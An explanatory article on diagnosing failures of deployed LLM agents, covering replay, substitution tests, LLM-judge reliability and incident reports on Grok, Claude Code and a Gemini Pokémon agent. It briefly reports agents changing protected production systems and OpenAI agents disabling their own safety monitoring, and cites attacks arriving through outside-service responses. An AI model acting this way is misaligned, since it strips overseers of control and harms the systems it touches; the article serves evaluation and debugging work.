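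People disagree about these cases too. In TraceElephant's first round of annotation, agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is partly because blame can be defined in different ways. Suppose the refund agent retrieves last year's page at step 3 and a checking step at step 6 fails to notice the date. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive error is step 3, because correcting it would have saved the run. Under TraceElephant's definition, it is step 6, because the run could still recover until the checker missed the date. A developer could reasonably repair either step.

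Counting labels across many traces can also mislead if the counts aren't compared with base rates. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that 84.9% of successful attacks in a safety benchmark arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure is little evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

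### Replaying a run from an earlier step

To test whether a suspected step caused a failure, replay goes back to that step, changes it, and lets the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) asks a model for several corrected versions of a step and re-executes everything after it. The step counts as responsible if at least one version leads to success.

That result can occur by chance. If the agent would succeed in 20% of attempts from that point anyway, five attempts give at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A fair test also reruns the unchanged step several times and compares the two success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer to this by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, but it validated the method only on synthetic examples.

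Replay also depends on the restored run matching the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of the model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored them, and compared what followed with the live run. Nine of the 24 continuations differed from the live run when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 differed when it was 20%. The saved states had omitted the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

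Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because all five copies of each state agreed. The final grade would not have revealed it either, because it never changed. Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that gives varying answers, in which case the tester has to compare success rates over repeated runs.

Tracing a failure is also harder when the agent has already acted on the error. If it has paid the refund, replacing the old policy page in its context creates a situation that could never have occurred, in which the agent has read the right rule but the refund has already been paid. The tester must also reverse the payment or restart from a point before it.

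So far, replay has improved fault location only slightly. On TraceElephant, it raised the number of correctly named steps from 67 to 73 out of 220, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Replacing one component with a correct version

A tester can find out which component to repair with a substitution test in which the replacement is known to be right. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, do this for memory with a benchmark called AgingBench. They run the same questions under three conditions: the agent as it is (P₁), the agent with a perfect search of its own notes (P₂), and the agent with the relevant parts of the original conversation (P₃). With accuracy A under each condition,

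search error = A(P₂) − A(P₁)

writing error = A(P₃) − A(P₂)

use error = 1 − A(P₃).

If an agent answers 50% of questions correctly as it is, 65% with perfect search and 90% when given the original conversation, then 15 points of its error come from search, 25 from writing notes and 10 from the model's use of what it read. HaluMem also scores stages of memory, but by comparing stored notes with reference facts.

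The researchers found that a stronger model improves only the stages it performs. With plain search over stored conversations, accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 37 points over 50 sessions with both GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Luna, because the search failed to supply the right passages. When the model managed its own notes, GPT-4o mini had lost 76% of the facts by the last session, and GPT-6 Luna had lost 9%. If an agent doesn't improve with a better model, its team should look at the components the model doesn't control.

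*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) applied the same method to navigation agents. Replacing the faulty output of one capability, such as perception or planning, with a correct one repaired 81% to 97% of failures. The tool that found these failures also supplied the correct outputs, so the rates may be lower for failures found by other means.

Zhu and colleagues warn that their three errors can guide repairs but do not divide the causes exactly, partly because the result can depend on the order in which the tester replaces the parts.

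### Repairs that work only together

Suppose the refund agent has both an unreliable search program and a schema that omits the unit of `amount`. The shop tests all four combinations and gets these invented results:

| | Faulty schema | Corrected schema |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty retrieval | 40% | 42% |
| Corrected retrieval | 45% | 70% |

Correcting retrieval alone adds 5 points and correcting the schema alone adds 2, so separate effects would predict 47% with both. The actual figure is 70%. The extra 23 points are the interaction:

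70 − 45 − 42 + 40 = 23.

If each task always gives the same result and neither repair does harm, then of every 100 tasks, 40 succeed with both faults present, 5 need only the right page, 2 need only the right unit, 23 need both, and 30 fail regardless. Neither repair alone gains the 23 points, so whichever the shop makes second appears to add them on top of its own. Fixing the schema second appears to add 25 points, and fixing retrieval second appears to add 28.

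*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to handle interactions, averaging each part's contribution over every possible order of the parts. Here retrieval would receive (5 + 28)/2 = 16.5 points and the schema (2 + 25)/2 = 13.5. The 23 points from their interaction are split equally, which is a reasonable convention rather than a finding about the agent.

A team that tests one change at a time might discard both repairs. With 100 independent tasks per combination, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of about 7 points, so gains of 5 and 2 points could easily be noise. The interaction estimate combines four uncertain figures, which raises its standard error to about 10 points and gives a 95% interval from 4 to 42.

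Five components, each with a faulty and a corrected version, have 32 combinations, which is usually too many to test. A team can run fewer tests by trying each repair alone and then all of them together. If the joint gain differs clearly from the sum of the separate gains, the team can investigate the pairs it suspects. The joint gain can be smaller than the sum when two components supply the same rule and the agent needs only one of them.

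### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of these methods rely on an LLM judge somewhere. Raw agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of runs are good, and a judge and a person each approve 90% at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that agreed with the person on 90% of those runs would have a kappa of only 0.44.

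Good judges do better than that. Jarmak reports that the best of four judges that sorted failures into categories agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.76. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether judges could tell if the agent or a defective task was to blame for a failed programming run. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run the code, reached 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people. When weaker models erred, they tended to blame the task and construct plausible defences of the agent.

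Agreement with human graders on overall scores is poor evidence that a judge can locate errors. On TRAIL's research traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.74, the highest of any model, but it located errors with only 20% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 55% despite a correlation of 0.46. Overall grades can also be badly wrong. In the diagnosis scenario, the judge gave 100% for completion, safety, memory and reasoning, although only a third of the runs finished, none consulted the policy first, and the agents changed protected production systems.

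Judges also have biases that more data will not remove. Mishra and colleagues note that judges are sensitive to the order of material in the prompt and favour text that resembles their own. Some judges are also less repeatable than others. In *ReCast*, GPT-5.6 Luna found the faulty step in Who&When's hand-built systems 19.0% of the time, give or take 3.7 points between repeated runs, whereas Qwen3.5-27B scored the same in every run. A judge can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeatability and accuracy need to be checked separately.

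Even unbiased mistakes by a judge shrink the measured effect of a repair. If the judge passes a share s of good runs and a share f of bad ones, an agent with a true success rate of p will appear to succeed at a rate of sp + f(1 − p). With s = 90% and f = 20%, the shop's improvement from 40% to 70% would look like one from 48% to 69%. A team can estimate s and f by having people label a sample of runs, and should do so for both versions of the agent because a change in writing style might affect the judge.

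The scoring program can be at fault too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planted 21 kinds of defect in the scoring code of three test domains. Its checks detected 56 of the 63 resulting cases, missed one and left six unresolved. Jarmak recommends ruling out scoring defects and broken test environments before blaming the agent, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations. Adding more judges does not settle such cases, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

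### Why a total score needs weights

A single score for the quality of a context has to combine the scores of its components, usually as

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ,

where each q is a component's score and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose one version of the shop's agent scores 90 for retrieval and 60 for guardrails, while another scores 70 and 75. With equal weights the first version wins, by 75 to 72.5. If guardrails carry 60% of the weight, the second wins, by 73 to 72. The measurements are the same in both cases.

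Experiments can show how much each component affects success, but weights estimated this way on one version of the agent may be wrong for the next. In the refund example, correcting retrieval raised the success rate by 5 points with a faulty schema and by 28 with a correct one. Success rates also don't reflect how much harm different failures do. The shop has to decide how many correctly handled refunds would make up for one payment to a thief, because testing the agent can't determine that.

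A total score can hide the different ways memory systems fail. In AgingBench with GPT-6 Luna, plain search lost none of the stored facts, but 54% of its answers about changed facts were out of date. A system that repeatedly condensed its memory gave outdated answers only 4% of the time but lost 97% of the facts. A shop that looks up old orders needs memory that retains facts, while a diary assistant depends more on up-to-date answers.

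Interpreting a total score also requires agreement about what it measures. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness with the same context, the difference is evidence about the models under those conditions. If each ran in its own separately tuned agent, the scores compare whole products, and a better memory or clearer tool descriptions could account for the gap. Testing whether either result is robust to a change of harness or search service requires runs under each condition.

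The shop can set a minimum score for each component that could cause serious harm, rather than combining all the scores into a total. Among the versions that meet every minimum, it can choose the one that completes the largest share of refunds correctly. Setting the minimums still takes judgement, but a high retrieval score can no longer make up for a weak guardrail.

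## Evidence from deployed agents: incident reports, vendor accounts and surveys

Companies sometimes investigate unplanned faults that users encounter in their deployed agents and publish the findings. These accounts are few and self-reported, but they cover conditions that tests tend to leave out, such as sessions that sit idle for an hour, hostile users, and several changes released within the same few weeks.

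### Outdated instructions in Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when a user tags it. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), on the night of July 7 the company updated a program that runs before the model, and the update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X.

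To find the cause, xAI removed lines and compared the results, as in a substitution test. It blamed three of the 11 added lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone of the post, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, matching the tone meant adding to the hate. The same lines would have done little visible harm in a thread about football, so a test with ordinary posts could have missed the problem.

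xAI says that it normally tests Grok's prompt and tools before release against the range of people who post on X. It did not explain whether this update went through those tests. A simpler check could have caught the fault: save the complete prompt before and after the update, and compare the two. The extra lines would have stood out without anyone running the model. The comparison has to use the prompt as the model receives it. xAI already published Grok's system prompt, but a reader of the published version would probably not have seen lines that another program added later.

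The same check would catch unauthorised edits. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* (Gold, CNN) reports that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" for that change.

The added lines may not have been the only cause of the July posts. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also edited Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. xAI's explanation doesn't mention this edit. Fortune (2025) reports that the new instructions were for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The Decoder describes New York Times tests which found that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

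If xAI left that edit in place while removing the added lines, its tests show only that the lines mattered in combination with the edit. xAI's statement also gives no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how much each line contributed.

The model could have contributed too. xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying model, and that its other services using Grok models were unaffected. This is good evidence that the model alone did not cause the posts, but a different model might not have matched the tone of a hateful thread, even with the same instructions.

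### A joke that came back through search

A week later, xAI described a separate problem with its new model, Grok 4, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When a user asked for Grok's surname, the model had no answer and searched the web. The results included a viral meme about "MechaHitler", and Grok gave undesirable answers based on it. When a user asked what Grok thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align its answer with the company's views.

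These are faults in retrieved documents and in how the model uses them. The meme was about Grok's name, so it was relevant to the question, but it was not a reliable source. xAI changed the prompt to reduce the problem. A component test could have paired questions that have no correct answer with search results that include a false but closely related page, and counted how often the model abstained. A fixed collection of documents would not have contained this meme, which was only days old, so an agent that searches the live web also needs tests on current results.

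### A lost history and a length limit in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
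| Older reasoning cleared after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was to a setting, not to the context, but it made the other two harder to find. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and at first neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Willison (2026) comments that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models did not cause them.

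The second change concerned the history that Claude Code keeps during a session, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its actions. To save money and time, the server stores recently processed prompts, but it drops them after a period of inactivity and must then process the whole prompt again when the next message arrives. InfoQ (2026) cites an example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned after an hour with 900,000 tokens in the context would use up a large part of their allowance with a single message. Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning a single time when a user resumed an idle session.

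Because of a bug, the program removed it again on every later turn. The agent could keep working, but it increasingly lacked the reasons for what it had already done. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Mason had inferred a similar loss in Gemini CLI from its prompts alone, but here the loss was shown to affect users.

The faulty change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A tester could have checked the history itself quickly by shortening the idle limit from an hour to a few seconds, letting one session cross it, sending several more messages, and checking which reasoning blocks each request contained. This test needs no LLM judge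 because the correct contents of each request are known.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code, so the result is weak evidence of how well such reviews work in general.

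The third change was a system prompt instruction telling Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic says the instruction had done harm in combination with other prompt changes.

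Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or how large they were, so it is hard to tell whether a drop this small is due to chance. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The drop appeared with two models, which makes chance less likely, although both attempted the same evaluation.

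Small losses are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks and a new version solves 3 percentage points fewer. If all runs are independent, a team needs about 1,800 runs of each version for a difference of that size to exceed the 95% margin of error. Comparing the same tasks under both versions reduces that number, but a team with 100 test cases still has little chance of detecting the loss.

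Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md file to keep changes meant for one model from applying to others. A check in the release software would be more dependable than a written instruction.

### The tea that Pokémon Blue does not contain

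*Gemini 2.5*, Google's 2025 technical report on its models of that name, describes an agent that an independent developer, Joel Zhang, built to play the 1990s game Pokémon Blue while viewers watched online. In that game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, the guard wants tea instead. Pokémon Blue has no tea, but the agent concluded at several points that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

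The mistaken belief came from the model's training, which had evidently covered both versions of the game, rather than from a faulty update. The agent's notes may then have preserved it. The program summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns, while the agent kept a separate list of goals. Google found that when false information about the game got into both the goals and the summaries, it could take a very long time to undo. The agent would pursue impossible goals, or deliberately let its whole team faint to be sent back to a healing centre, which cost it half its money.

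A second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns and was supposed to point out hallucinations. Google reports that this reviewer was itself a source of fixations. It read the same context as the agent, so it had no independent evidence to correct a false note. A fixed check would have been more reliable, since the game has a known list of items and a program could reject any goal that names an item not on the list.

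Breunig calls the tea a favourite example of context poisoning. Google more cautiously describes the tea as a hallucination from training, and context poisoning as an especially severe form of the wider problem. Its account therefore does not establish that the notes kept the search going. Replaying the game several times from the same point, with and without the tea in the goals and summaries, would test this.

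For a second playthrough, the system prompt instructed the model to act as a newcomer and disregard its knowledge of the game. The agent then avoided several mistakes carried over from other Pokémon games, although Google thinks the prompt may also have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. This is weak evidence of the prompt's effect because it compares only two playthroughs, and the developer had also added a tool partway through the first.

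### What an incident report can establish

An incident report can show that a failure happens in practice, even at a company that tests its product. The change that caused the history bug, for example, had passed enough tests to make a convincing case that it was safe. A team can turn each published case into a test of its own agent. The shop, for instance, could leave a refund conversation idle for an hour and then check whether the agent still treats the customer's identity as proven.

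These reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because neither xAI nor Anthropic published the number of affected runs or the total number of runs. Companies also tend to explain failures after users have complained in public, so the published cases are mostly failures that users could see. If the refund agent skips an eligibility check but still pays the right amount, nobody complains, so the failure goes unreported.

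A sudden change is also easier to trace than a fault present from the start, because the team can compare the agent before and after. If a tool schema has always omitted the unit of `amount`, the team has no earlier, fault-free version to compare against. None of the cases above involves a tool schema, but that is not evidence that faulty schemas are rare in deployed agents.

The named component may also not be the only cause. A company has an interest in blaming something it has already deleted, and an investigation may stop once a plausible fault turns up. Reports in which the company reran the agent with and without the suspected text, as xAI and Anthropic did, deserve more trust than those that rely on reading the record. Sometimes the operator cannot identify a cause. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according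 to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, among other sources, and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The incidents at xAI and Anthropic fit that pattern. But this conclusion does not include a rate, and because the review draws on published incidents, it is also affected by whatever determines which incidents get published.

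### How teams test deployed agents

Surveys can give rates, although the best available one has few answers on testing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents answered the one about evaluation methods, which allowed more than one choice. The intervals below are calculated from the number of answers.

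| Method | Share of 31 respondents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| LLM judge | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% | 26% to 59% |

Human review is probably the most common method, but the order of the other two is uncertain. The paper's abstract states that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey question allowed several answers, so it cannot show which method a team relies on most. Of the respondents, 39% combined an LLM judge with human review. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge also combined it with human review, and some sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

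The intervals understate the uncertainty because the respondents are not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited them through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and social networks, and found the first interviewees through their own professional contacts. People who attend such events may test their agents more carefully than most. Companies also decided whether their teams could take part. The answers date from 2025, and the researchers advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

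The survey does not report how many teams test their search program, memory or tool schemas separately. The interviews suggest that even tests of the whole agent are often informal. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected results, and relied on methods such as user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests with real users. Some said that public data did not exist in their field or that every client needed a different set-up. One team, whose agent helps to obtain approval from insurers, learns of some mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval.

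Some teams also kept older models running because a newer one would have broken their agents. They had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, much as Anthropic wrote its length limits for Opus 4.7. A team in this position needs to retest its instructions whenever it changes the model, even if the instructions stay the same.

The survey also does not show how many human reviewers see the full trace and how many read only the final reply. Teams that built test sets usually started with a small set of questions and expert answers, then added cases from real conversations. This keeps the tests close to what users ask, but a case from a conversation is added only after a user has encountered the problem.
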